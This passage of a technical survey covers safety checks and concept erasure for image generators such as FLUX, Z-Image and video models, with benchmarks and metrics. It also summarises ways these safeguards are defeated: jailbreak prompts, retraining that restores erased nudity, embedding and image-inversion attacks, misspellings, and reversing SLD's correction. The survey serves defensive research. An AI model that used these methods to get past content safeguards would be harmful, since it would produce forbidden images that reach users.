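OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 gives results for each layer. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures, ran them with the checks switched off and used an automated grader to decide which pictures broke its policy. It then counted how many of these each check would have stopped. The test covered the standard "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws:

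| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both checks | 27 | 58 |

If the two checks made mistakes independently, about 20 pictures would get past both in instant mode and 56 in thinking mode. The actual numbers are only slightly higher, so each check still has a good chance of stopping a picture that the other misses.

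As a further safeguard, OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures, and it produced far fewer forbidden pictures than the other mode. The checks caught a smaller share of these, possibly because they were less obvious. As a result, the share of all pictures that broke the policy and got past both checks was almost the same in the two modes, at 0.9% and 0.8%.

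For the next version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that forbidden pictures would have reached the user for 1.09% of the test prompts with the Sunburst model and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. None of these differences was statistically significant. The rate for Images 2.0 is higher here than in its own system card, which shows that rates from different sets of prompts are not comparable.

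The checks block far more attempts on some subjects than on others. When prompts aimed at sexual pictures, Sunburst produced a safe picture in only 10.4% of attempts, and the checks blocked 89.1%. For political prompts, it produced a safe picture in 90.4% of attempts, and the checks blocked only 9.2%. Without the checks, a service would therefore mainly have a problem with sexual content.

Neither card gives a rate for harmless pictures that the checks block by mistake. Such mistakes happen elsewhere. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user in the lingerie and sleepwear trade complained that Google's image model of that name kept blocking ordinary product pictures. One complaint does not show how common the problem is. But OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that users create 4 billion pictures a week, so if the checks wrongly blocked even 1% of that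 number, they would stop 40 million harmless pictures a week.

The miss rate applies only to prompts written to cause trouble. If one request in 10,000 were such a prompt, there would be 400,000 of them a week, and a miss rate of 1.09% would let through about 4,400 forbidden pictures.

Developers choose the prompts for their own tests, and outsiders have found gaps. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that a simple prompt that had made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent pictures also worked on SpaceXAI's Grok. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, repeated its spring tests of six image generators in October and found that only one company had made real safety improvements (Ahmed and Doyle, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, 2026).

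### When users have the weights

After reports like these, a hosted service can lower a threshold, block a new type of prompt or replace a classifier within a day, and every user gets the change at once. A local user or a company that builds on the model can remove the same protections just as quickly. Schramowski and colleagues found that the website Lexica generated pictures that the Stable Diffusion checker would have withheld. SLD can also be misused, because reversing the sign of its correction steers pictures towards the unwanted concept.

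For an open-weight model, a developer can use the same kind of correction as a training goal. Xiahou and colleagues' method, Concept Acupuncturist, uses a sparse autoencoder to find the cross-attention block most closely associated with the target. It records the block's inputs and calculates what the outputs should be after the target's features are multiplied by a negative number. It then trains the block to produce these corrected outputs while keeping its outputs for other prompts unchanged. The finished model does not need the autoencoder, so it generates images as fast as before and has no added module for a local user to remove.

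When SDXL-Turbo generated images in a single step, Concept Acupuncturist beat the best competing method at suppressing four concepts by an average of 36 percentage points. Part of this lead may be due to the choice of model, since many older methods were designed for generators that take dozens of steps. The developer has to find a suitable suppression strength for each concept by trial and error, and a local user can still retrain the block.

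## Transformer, autoregressive and video generators

Most of the methods described so far were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Unlike that model, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, both from 2024, process the prompt and the picture in shared attention layers, use a language model to help encode the prompt, and predict a velocity instead of noise.

### What the new design breaks

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, information passes through cross-attention only from the prompt to the image. FLUX puts prompt tokens and image patches into one sequence, in which every item can attend to every other. Its "dual-stream" blocks have separate weights for text and image, and its "single-stream" blocks use the same weights for both. ESD-x, UCE and MACE change cross-attention layers, which FLUX doesn't have, so a developer has to apply them elsewhere, usually to the text weights of the dual-stream blocks.

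Another problem with UCE is that its formula relies on a word having the same key and value throughout generation. In FLUX, a word's representation picks up information from the unfinished picture as it passes through the network, so a formula calculated from the prompt alone can't be exact beyond the first layers.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, adapted older methods to FLUX.1 dev and counted exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts. UCE reduced the count from 605 to 173, the same 71% reduction as in an earlier test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the FID worsened from 21.3 to 30.7. ESD-u reduced the count by only 48%, compared with 83% on the older model. The researchers were testing competitors to their own method, so better adaptations may exist.

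FLUX's text encoders make it harder to find synonyms or neighbouring concepts by measuring distances between embeddings. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses only CLIP, whose embeddings work well for single words. FLUX adds T5, a language model that represents whole sentences. When Fan and colleagues looked for the words closest to "nude" in T5, they got "lean", "deer" and "girl". They therefore took synonyms from NLTK, a text-processing toolkit, and had the language model GPT-4o pick unrelated concepts to preserve. T5's embedding of a prompt can also contain about 18 times as many numbers as CLIP's, which slows down any method that searches for embeddings during training.

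The change to velocity is easier to deal with. FLUX mixes the latent z and the noise ε along a straight line, and the network predicts the direction from one to the other:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z+t\,\epsilon,\qquad v=\epsilon-z$$

Rearranging gives ε = z_t + (1 − t)v. The two kinds of prediction therefore differ only by a factor and a term that is the same for every prompt, and ESD's reversed guidance keeps its form:

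$$r=v_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\bigl[v_{\theta_0}(z_t,c)-v_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

### EraseAnything: two competing objectives

EraseAnything (2025) was the first erasure method built for FLUX. Its successor, EraseAnything++, trains a LoRA on the text weights of the dual-stream blocks for 1,000 updates. The erasing loss combines reversed guidance with a penalty on attention to the target word. The method shuffles the words of each training prompt so that the penalty doesn't depend on the target word's position.

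The preservation loss L_p keeps the predictions for harmless prompts unchanged, such as "girl" when the target is "nude". It also has a term that should make the model's attention to the target word resemble its attention to three unrelated words, and not its attention to a synonym such as "naked". (Minimising the published formula would have the opposite effect, so anyone who reimplements it should check the sign against the released code.)

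Training minimises L_e + λL_p and adjusts λ after every update:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\!\left(0,\;\lambda-\beta\left[\frac{L_p^{\text{before}}-L_p^{\text{after}}}{\alpha}+\delta\right]\right)$$

Here α is the learning rate (0.001), β is 0.1 and δ is a small tolerance. If an update raises L_p from 0.500 to 0.502, the fraction is −2 and λ rises by about 0.2, so the next update puts more weight on preservation. If L_p falls, λ falls too. The developer sets how much damage to accept per update instead of guessing a fixed λ.

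EraseAnything++ reduced the number of exposed body parts from 605 to 182, compared with 199 for the original EraseAnything, and hardly changed the FID. Objects can be harder to erase. When Zhang and colleagues tested the original EraseAnything on 12 kinds of object, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 29% of pictures on average, but in 85% for French horns and 80% for churches.

### Differential Vector Erasure: correcting the direction

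Zhang and colleagues ran that test for Differential Vector Erasure (DVE), their method that pushes FLUX towards an anchor whenever its prediction moves towards the target. DVE left 3.3% of the erased objects recognisable. It reduced the nudity count to 146 without training, but a picture took 16.4 seconds instead of 5.5 on a consumer graphics card. Correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps cut the time to 8.6 seconds but raised the nudity count to 212. Averaging the directions in advance removed almost all of the delay, but the nudity count was 226 and the FID rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

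Older methods that act during generation transferred unevenly. SAFREE left 440 body parts, and SLD left 362 at its maximum setting. Stronger SLD settings lowered the count to 218 but blurred the pictures. A plain negative prompt left only 163, though it often failed when a short prompt named the unwanted object.

### FlowErase: erasure as a reward

The methods so far specify which prediction the model should make. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) only scores finished pictures and lets the model find out how to get a better score. For each prompt that asks for nudity, the model generates eight pictures. A detector rates how harmless and how explicit each one is, and CLIP measures how well it matches a clean version of the prompt:

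$$R=\text{harmless}-2\times\text{explicit}+\text{CLIP match}$$

A picture with values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 1.0, and one with 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 scores −1.1. Training makes pictures that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. For objects and styles, the reward is the CLIP match alone.

In some batches, the model instead gets ordinary prompts and is rewarded for pictures that match the prompt and resemble a reference picture. The program uses more of these batches when erasure is going well and fewer when it isn't. The model has to generate pictures of the target during training, so a developer can't use the method directly to erase images that are illegal to create.

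The experiments used FLUX.1 schnell, a faster version of the model. The number of exposed body parts fell from 602 to 53, by far the largest reduction, although detections of male genitals rose from 4 to 11. When the researchers erased ten kinds of object one at a time, the model drew the erased object at 0.8% of its original rate and the other nine at 98%. Erasing all ten at once raised the FID from the original model's 43.6 to 75.1.

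Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FlowErase-OPD*, avoid this damage by erasing each concept separately and then merging the results. They used FlowErase-RL to make 12 erased models, one each for nudity, Van Gogh's style and ten objects. These serve as teachers for a single LoRA. The student model generates a picture, and at every step training compares its next position μ_θ with the position that the relevant teacher k would choose from the same point:

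$$L=\sum_t\tfrac12\left\lVert\mu_\theta(x_t,t)-\mu_k(x_t,t)\right\rVert_2^2$$

For ordinary captions, the teacher is the original model. Adding this teacher alone raised the share of nude pictures that survived erasure from 11% to 33%. More training on the concepts that lagged behind brought the share back to 11%.

The merged model left 66 body parts and had an FID of 21.1, compared with 168 and 64.7 when FlowErase-RL erased all 12 concepts together. But Sun and colleagues did not test whether the merged model could still draw objects similar to the erased ones. A developer also has to train all the teachers first.

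| Method | Body parts, FLUX.1 dev | FID, dev | Body parts, FLUX.1 schnell | FID, schnell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 21.3 | 602 | 22.0 |
| ESD | 312–506 | 22.5–23.1 | 419 | 21.6 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.7 | – | – |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.8 | 360 | 23.2 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.7 | – | – |
| DVE | 146 | 21.7 | 201 | 23.9 |
| FlowErase-RL | – | – | 53 | 21.3 |
| FlowErase-OPD | – | – | 66 | 21.1 |

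The range for ESD covers its two variants. Results on one version of FLUX don't predict results on the other well. On the dev version, DVE hardly affected objects that it wasn't meant to erase. *FlowErase-RL* found that on the schnell version, DVE reduced such objects to 19% of their original rate, possibly because DVE's settings suit only dev.

### Attacks on erased FLUX models

*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods for erasing nudity from FLUX.1 dev. On 109 prompts that tend to produce nudity, the edited models still drew it 10% to 44% of the time. After the researchers briefly retrained a small set of text-related weights, the rates rose to between 72% and 99%.

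This shows that the erasures offer little protection against someone who retrains the model. It is weaker evidence that the concept survived intact, because the same retraining raised the original model's rate from 44% to 100%. The retraining therefore does more than undo an erasure, and the study did not include a model that had never learned nudity for comparison.

Jiang and colleagues also found that some prompt attacks designed for CLIP work badly on FLUX. Ring-A-Bell, which shifts a prompt's embedding towards a concept, produced slightly less nudity from the original model than the unaltered prompts did, so a low success rate for this attack does not show that a concept was erased well. An automated search that used the model's weights succeeded in 64% to 98% of cases, but took more than 20 minutes per prompt.

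### Single-stream transformers

Z-Image, a 2025 generator with 6 billion weights, consists entirely of single-stream blocks. Ordinary fine-tuning with ESD or EraseAnything turns its pictures into noise, because the matrices that process the target word also process every patch of the picture. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, solved this by adding a LoRA that acts only on the text tokens:

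$$H'=HW+S\,H\,\Delta W$$

H contains the representations of all tokens, W is the shared matrix and ΔW is the LoRA. The matrix S has a one for each text token and a zero for each image token, so the image tokens' keys, queries and values still come from W alone. A developer therefore can't merge the LoRA into W, and a local user can leave it out.

With this change, older methods work on Z-Image again. On the I2P prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of body parts from 649 to 362, and MACE reduced it to 199. Z-Erase, which uses an adjustable λ like that of EraseAnything++, reached 161 with almost no change in FID. UCE reached 157 but again damaged other pictures, with an FID of 38.4 instead of 26.3.

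A much simpler method is to set all attention to the target word to zero. Jiang and colleagues found that this left nudity in 22% of pictures from a set of 285 prompts, and in 83% after a Ring-A-Bell attack. The corresponding rates for Z-Erase were 11% and 25%. A misspelling such as "Eiffle" can also defeat the method, because the program no longer finds the word but the model still responds to it as if it were spelled correctly.

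### Generators that produce a picture token by token

Some generators don't remove noise at all. As *Obliviate* (2026) explains, autoregressive generators represent a picture as a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and predict them one after another, as a language model predicts words:

$$p(x\,|\,y)=\prod_k p(x_k\,|\,x_1,\dots,x_{k-1},y)$$

Autoregressive image generators have no noise prediction or velocity to redirect, so training has to change which tokens they choose. *EAR* (2025) adapts ESD to one such model, Janus-Pro, by training it to generate the tokens of a substitute picture when given a prompt for the concept being removed. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the substitute's token. The loss is 2.3 when p is 10% and 0.2 when p is 80%.

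In an autoregressive generator, each token depends on the earlier ones, so a small error near the start can affect everything after it. *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) addresses this problem in visual autoregressive models, which predict a coarse version of the whole picture and then finer ones. The method supplies extra image tokens during training to stop errors from accumulating, and applies the erasing loss only to selected tokens.

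*SACE* (2026) reproduced both methods and found that they erased concepts incompletely and took a lot of computation to train. It attributes this to their treating every scale alike, even though the coarsest scale largely determines what the picture shows in the visual autoregressive model Infinity. *SACE* proposes a competing method, so its findings need confirmation, but developers can't yet rely on erasure for these generators as much as for FLUX.

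### Video

In video generators, attention layers also connect frames, so a concept that is missing from the first frame can return in a later one. These models also differ in what they are trained to predict, so a developer has to rewrite the erasing loss for each one. According to *CleanVideo* (2026), HunyuanVideo predicts ε − z, as FLUX does, while CogVideoX predicts α_tε − σ_tz.

Fan and colleagues extended EraseAnything++ to Open-Sora 2.0, an open-weight video generator. They applied all the image losses to the first frame, then trained on whole clips so that the erasure would last to the end. For detailed prompts that asked for nudity, a detector flagged 17.3% of frames, down from 58.6%. With two methods from 2025, T2VUnlearning and VideoEraser, it flagged 19.7% and 21.5%.

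The methods differed more in their side effects. The original model produced real movement in 57.6% of videos and EraseAnything++ in 55.8%, but VideoEraser did so in 19.4% because it often froze the scene. T2VUnlearning sometimes removed the whole person instead of the nudity. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) also found that T2VUnlearning did heavy damage in a smaller CogVideoX model. Across ten erased objects, it lowered the average image-quality score from 0.55 to 0.39, while the paper's own method lowered it to 0.47.

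Fan and colleagues measured how often a concept returns by checking the remaining frames of videos whose first tenth contained no nudity. Nudity appeared later in 7.2% of these videos, and in 23.6% when the researchers left out the training on whole clips. A test of only the opening frames would miss these failures.

### Choosing a method for a current model

A company that runs FLUX on its own servers can start with DVE, using it only in the early steps if speed matters, and keep checking prompts and finished pictures. For models with open weights, EraseAnything++ is the simplest option with published code. FlowErase-RL removes more nudity, and FlowErase-OPD is worth its extra training runs when there are several targets. Z-Erase is the obvious choice for Z-Image. Developers of autoregressive generators should rely mainly on filtered training data and output checks.

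Results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 are useful for choosing an approach for these generators but not for predicting how well it will work. Reversed guidance, anchors and preservation losses all carry over in some form, but they can perform better or worse than they did on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD-u was much weaker on FLUX, while FlowErase-RL did far more damage to Stable Diffusion 1.4, raising its FID from 34.9 to 56.4.

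Evidence on removing artists' styles carries over least to these generators. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a classifier never ranked Van Gogh first for pictures from the original FLUX.1 dev, and ranked him in its top three for only 12% of them. A model would almost certainly pass such a test even if the erasure had no effect, so a developer should first check that the original model produces the style.

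## Measuring removal and the damage to everything else

A type of prompt can measure removal only if the original model can draw the target from that type, not just from the target's name. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) used long prompts that described celebrities without naming them. A face classifier recognised the person in only 7.5% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the 0.3% measured after a UCE edit is weak evidence of removal.

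Once a developer has checked this, a full test compares the original and erased models on the same prompts and from the same starting noise:

- Removal: prompts that name the target, then synonyms, translations and descriptions that avoid the name.
- Neighbours: concepts that resemble the target or often appear with it.
- Everything else: unrelated concepts, prompts that combine several objects, and picture quality.

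Researchers summarise removal in two ways. Let N₀ be the number of the original model's pictures that show the target, N the number of the erased model's pictures that show it, and M the number of pictures from each model. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses an erasure rate (ER), and *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* an erasure proportion (EP):

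$$\text{ER}=1-\frac{N}{M},\qquad \text{EP}=\frac{N_0-N}{N_0}$$

Human labellers found nudity in 15.5% of the pictures the original model generated from I2P's 4,703 prompts. Before any erasure, the model therefore already has an erasure rate of 84.5%, but its erasure proportion is zero.

### Prompts and detectors

I2P covers seven kinds of inappropriate content, including hate and self-harm, so most of its prompts have little to do with nudity. Only about 730 of them (15.5%) produce any nudity for an erasure to remove. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) had a language model write more direct prompts for *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. With the original model, these prompts produced unsafe pictures 65% of the time, compared with 34% for I2P.

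NudeNet, the usual nudity detector, gives each exposed body part it finds a confidence score, and the tester chooses the threshold above which a part counts. If an erased model's pictures contain parts with scores of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.8, all three count at a threshold of 0.3 but only one counts at 0.6. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more nudity. NudeNet also detects feet, armpits and bellies, so a count of "exposed body parts" can include the feet of a clothed person. Differences in the threshold and in which parts are counted may explain why the original model's I2P count was 796 in the first test of ESD and 646 in the test of RECE.

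NudeNet can't detect violence or horror, so the 2025 comparison of methods for removing unsafe content used a model that answers questions about images. The researchers chose this model after testing several detectors on 8,015 images that people had labelled.

Classifiers for faces and styles assign each picture a label from a fixed list. The face classifier in *EMMA* covers 2,300 celebrities, and Moon and colleagues put its accuracy at 98%. Style is harder to classify, and a classifier with 129 styles recognised the requested one in only 68% of the original model's pictures. With both kinds of classifier, a ruined picture counts as a successful erasure because the target isn't in it, so a person should check a sample of the pictures.

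Where no classifier exists, Moon and colleagues use a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. It is given three pictures of the target from the original model and reasons step by step about whether a new picture shows the same thing. It correctly judged 83.2% of pictures of Disney characters and 82.5% of pictures of art styles. Most of its errors are probably misses rather than false alarms, because it found the erased style in only 3.8% of pictures from one erased model. If so, the true rates for surviving styles are about a fifth higher than reported.

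### What zero failures prove

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, tested 17 erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 200 I2P prompts for which the original model had drawn nudity every time. Six of the erased models drew none. Their true failure rate could still be well above zero. If a model draws nudity with probability p, independently for each picture, the chance of 200 clean pictures is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% at

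$$p=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 1.5\%$$

The test therefore rules out rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but it does not rule out lower rates. At 1.5%, a million similar requests would produce 15,000 nude pictures. When a test produces no nude pictures, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of pictures, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 pictures, none of them nude.

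The limit rises if the detector misses some targets, from 1.5% to 1.8% if it misses one in six. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test, so prompts optimised to bring the concept back need a separate test.

### CLIP score and FID

CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. It is the cosine of the angle between their CLIP embeddings. Some papers multiply it by 100, so 0.31 and 31 can be the same score. The score reflects the overall match, so it can drop only slightly when an important object is missing from the picture.

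FID compares two sets of pictures, usually generated ones and real photographs. A ready-made network describes each picture with a list of features. FID then compares the means μ and the covariances Σ (how much the features vary, and how they vary together) of the real set r and the generated set g:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

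With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the real pictures, and 0.5 and 1.5 across the generated ones, the FID is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

FID is calculated without the prompts, so a model that drew a perfect dog for every "cat" and a perfect cat for every "dog" could have the same FID as one that got them right. FID also depends on the number of pictures and on the reference set. Wei and colleagues compared celebrity portraits with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and found that ESD improved the FID from 130 to 84. This is probably because the erased model drew fewer portraits, which would bring its pictures closer to everyday scenes without making them better.

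Moon and colleagues also measure the FID between the original model's pictures and the erased model's, which directly shows how much an erasure has changed the pictures. It averaged 3.2 for concept ablation and 21.6 for Selective Amnesia.

### What the large comparisons found

UnlearnCanvas, a 2024 benchmark for removing styles and objects, uses a specially made set of stylised pictures and records training time and memory use. It tests each target with a single prompt that names it, and according to Wei and colleagues it does not test similar concepts separately. Later benchmarks filled these gaps.

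The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of unsafe content. It rates six aspects: removal and picture quality, match with the prompt, damage to similar concepts, prompts in other languages, resistance to attack, and cost. Moon and colleagues used about 10,000 prompts per concept to measure removal from Stable Diffusion 1.5. For similar concepts, they took the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to each target. The table gives the share of pictures that showed the requested concept:

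| Method | Celebrities | Styles | Intellectual property | Unsafe content | Similar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 64% | 68% | 65% | 59% |
| SLD | 1% | 21% | 35% | 34% | 50% |
| Concept ablation | 2% | 41% | 33% | 44% | 53% |
| ESD | 9% | 10% | 5% | 34% | 26% |
| UCE | 0% | 36% | 3% | 60% | 54% |
| Selective Amnesia | 0% | 20% | 16% | 33% | 13% |
| Receler | 1% | 4% | 3% | 27% | 32% |
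| MACE | 0% | 20% | 5% | 34% | 31% |

Receler, a fine-tuning method that also trains against prompts designed to bring the concept back, removed the most overall but lost nearly half of the similar concepts. UCE preserved similar concepts well but removed hardly any unsafe content. Every method removed celebrities, so success with them is weak evidence that a method will work on other targets. After concept ablation, celebrities appeared in 2% of pictures from English prompts, but in 13% when the prompts were translated into five other languages.

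*EMMA*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, covers 206 concepts and concentrates on indirect descriptions. For a dog, one description mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail that wants to go for a walk. The results for 79 everyday objects show how much a test with names alone can miss:

| Method | Target drawn when named | Target drawn from a long description | Similar objects drawn | Random objects drawn |
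|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 76.8% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| Concept ablation | 83.5% | 78.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 74.6% | 87.8% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 86.0% | 93.4% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 79.4% | 91.6% |

MACE looks nearly perfect in the first column, but describing the object brought it back in three pictures out of ten. Testing only random objects would also have hidden most of the damage. Wei and colleagues also checked for social bias by measuring whether pictures of "a person" looked more like those of "a man" or "a woman". ESD shifted the pictures of "a person" further towards men in all five domains tested.

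In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested erasure with more than text prompts. They erased ten kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats, and tried to recover them with embeddings learned through textual inversion. They also inverted images, running the generation steps backwards from a picture to find the noise that would lead to it, and then had the erased model generate from that noise.

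| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 27% | 19% | 15% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41% | 36% | 12% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91% | 90% | 56% |
| Image inverted with the erased model, empty prompt | 93% | 95% | 94% |

The last row is weaker evidence than it seems. The noise produced by inverting a picture already contains much of that picture, so a model might rebuild an airplane from it without having any concept of an airplane. A model never trained on pictures of airplanes would have been a useful control. The result still matters for services that let users edit uploaded pictures.

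The 2025 comparison for unsafe content gave 13 methods the same 14 terms to remove, from "nudity" to "exposed bone", and tested them on four sets of prompts. SLD at its maximum setting removed 92% of the unsafe pictures, a plain negative prompt 72% and SalUn 64%. UCE removed 26% and ESD-u only 5%, although ESD-u had removed 83% of nudity in its original test. The researchers used each method's recommended settings and suspect that the fine-tuning methods need different ones for each concept. Horror was the hardest theme for these methods, probably because it depends more on atmosphere than on particular objects.

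This comparison also measured whether the methods removed the right body parts. SLD's medium setting reduced exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks by 12 percentage points more than feet, armpits and bellies. SalUn reduced the harmless parts by 6 points more than the ones it was supposed to remove.

### Why similar and co-occurring concepts suffer

Related words have similar embeddings, so changing the response to "cat" also changes the response to "tiger". Researchers call this concept entanglement, and it can connect things that people would not think of as related. After Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, the share of recognisable bananas fell from 80% to 20% with ESD and 10% with Receler. MACE's model drew bananas in the wrong colour. (These figures come from only ten pictures each.)

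*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) presents EraseBench, which tests such connections systematically. It covers more than 100 concepts, including lookalikes, artists with similar styles, members of the same category such as goldfish and guppies, and pairs such as sun and moon. CLIP recognised similar artists in 69% of the original model's pictures, compared with 61% after UCE erased one artist and 23% after Receler did. For the other half of a pair, the figures were 89%, 86% and 58%. UCE preserved related concepts better but was weaker at removal, as CLIP still recognised 42% of the erased objects, compared with 8% for Receler.

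One way to reduce the damage to neighbouring concepts is to add them to the preservation list. Amara and colleagues tried this when erasing "cat", adding tigers, panthers and other similar animals. Images of those animals improved but did not fully recover, and cats gradually reappeared. Adding unrelated concepts, such as houses and boats, did not prevent the distortions.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts that combine 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials. Detectors recognised the concepts that should have survived in about 92% of the original model's pictures, but in only 53% to 68% after erasure. Losses were largest for the concepts closest to the target. Erasing "blue couch", for example, also removed blue chairs.

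An erased object's attributes can also move to something else in the picture. After "couch" was erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant produced blue plants. Across all such prompts, the wrong object took on the attribute in 35% of the original model's pictures and in 52% to 61% of pictures made after erasure. Saha and colleagues traced this to cross-attention. When the bench in "a wooden bench and a bird" disappeared, the attention for "wooden" moved to the bird.

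Things that appear together in pictures are at risk even if they look nothing alike. Nearly every picture of nudity contains a person, so training a model away from those pictures can also train it away from people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, measured this by generating pictures of "a person" and asking CLIP to choose the best description from "person" and 80 unrelated objects. The share of correct choices is the CARE score:

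| Method used to erase nudity | CARE score for "person" | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.314 | 14.1 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.293 | 12.7 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.305 | 13.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.293 | 15.5 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.291 | 17.8 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO both train against attempts to recover the target. STEREO's model had almost lost the ability to draw a recognisable person, yet its CLIP score was only 7% lower than the original model's. MACE had the same CLIP score as AdvUnlearn and kept almost all of its ability to draw people. But after erasing Van Gogh's style, it did poorly on stars, which often appear in pictures in that style, with a CARE score of 0.05.

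The CARE scores agreed well with people's inspection of the pictures (a correlation of 0.905), but they depend on the scoring model. When Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar model called SigLIP, AdvUnlearn's score rose to 0.80, the highest in the test, which contradicts their statement that the ranking stayed the same. Their method, ReCARE, collects words for harmless things that appear in pictures of the target and preserves them during training. It removed nudity from the images generated with all the plain test prompts and kept a CARE score of 0.94.

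### Lost counting and spatial skill

Erasing nudity can also damage prompts that have nothing to do with people, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". Komaei Koma and colleagues measured this with two existing benchmarks, GenEval and T2I-CompBench++. They check whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. The table combines the nudity test on 200 prompts with two of the GenEval tasks:

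| Method | Nudity removed | FID | Two objects correct | Count correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17.9 | 35% | 28% |
| SPM | 59% | 18.0 | 32% | 31% |
| ESD | 93% | 18.0 | 24% | 21% |
| UCE | 94% | 18.2 | 27% | 29% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 18.3 | 34% | 29% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 18.5 | 20% | 26% |
| SalUn | 100% | 23.0 | 4% | 10% |

ESD has almost the same FID as the original model, but it is nearly a third worse at drawing two requested objects together. Spatial skill suffered most on T2I-CompBench++, where the average score for placing objects correctly fell by 41%. On GenEval, the original model placed objects correctly only 3% of the time, which is too low a baseline to measure a loss.

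Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that methods consistently trade off removing nudity against composing pictures correctly. The overall pattern supports this, but ACE is an exception. It removed nearly all the nudity and kept its average score on both benchmarks, although its score for spatial placement on T2I-CompBench++ fell by 31%. The trade-off therefore seems to come from the methods as well as the task.

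### Erasing many concepts

Developers often need to erase more than one thing, partly because erasing a category doesn't erase its members. After Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", prompts for specific types, such as cars and buses, still produced vehicles more than 90% of the time.

The damage tends to grow with the number of concepts erased, as it did when UCE erased 500 artists instead of 100. MACE performed fairly well when erasing a hundred celebrities, but its FID was 51.2 after erasing the 14 unsafe terms in the 2025 comparison, compared with 18.8 when Komaei Koma and colleagues used it to erase only nudity. The two tests used different settings, so the number of terms may not explain the whole gap.

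The choice of concepts to erase together also affects how distorted pictures of similar concepts become. Amara and colleagues scored these pictures for freedom from distortion. The score was 78.3 after erasing a concept with its synonyms, 71.9 after erasing the concept alone, and 71.4 after erasing it with unrelated concepts.

Erasing concepts one after another lets small losses accumulate. If each erasure left a neighbouring concept recognisable in 98% of the pictures where it had been recognisable before, 50 erasures would leave it recognisable in 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of the original pictures. Real losses may not multiply so neatly, but comparing each version only with the previous one could easily miss the trend. A developer who adds targets over time should also compare each version with the original model. Saha and colleagues found that erasing variants such as "red couch" and "large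 couch" in sequence removed couches more thoroughly than erasing them all at once, but they did not measure how the sequence affected other concepts.

### What a developer should publish

Averages and percentages without counts hide most of the problems above. A useful report would contain:

- The model version, the method's settings, the full list of erased concepts and the prompts.
- For each target, the number of pictures that show it before and after erasure, with a 95% upper limit, for example "3 of 3,000 pictures (at most 0.26%)". Names, synonyms, descriptions and translations need separate figures.
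- The detector, its version and threshold, and how often it disagreed with people on a sample of the erased model's pictures.
- The same counts for similar and co-occurring concepts, which the developer should choose before seeing any results.
- Scores for drawing two objects, counting and placement, next to the original model's.
- The CLIP score, and the FID with its reference set and number of pictures.
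- Separate removal figures for learned embeddings and uploaded images, if users can supply them.

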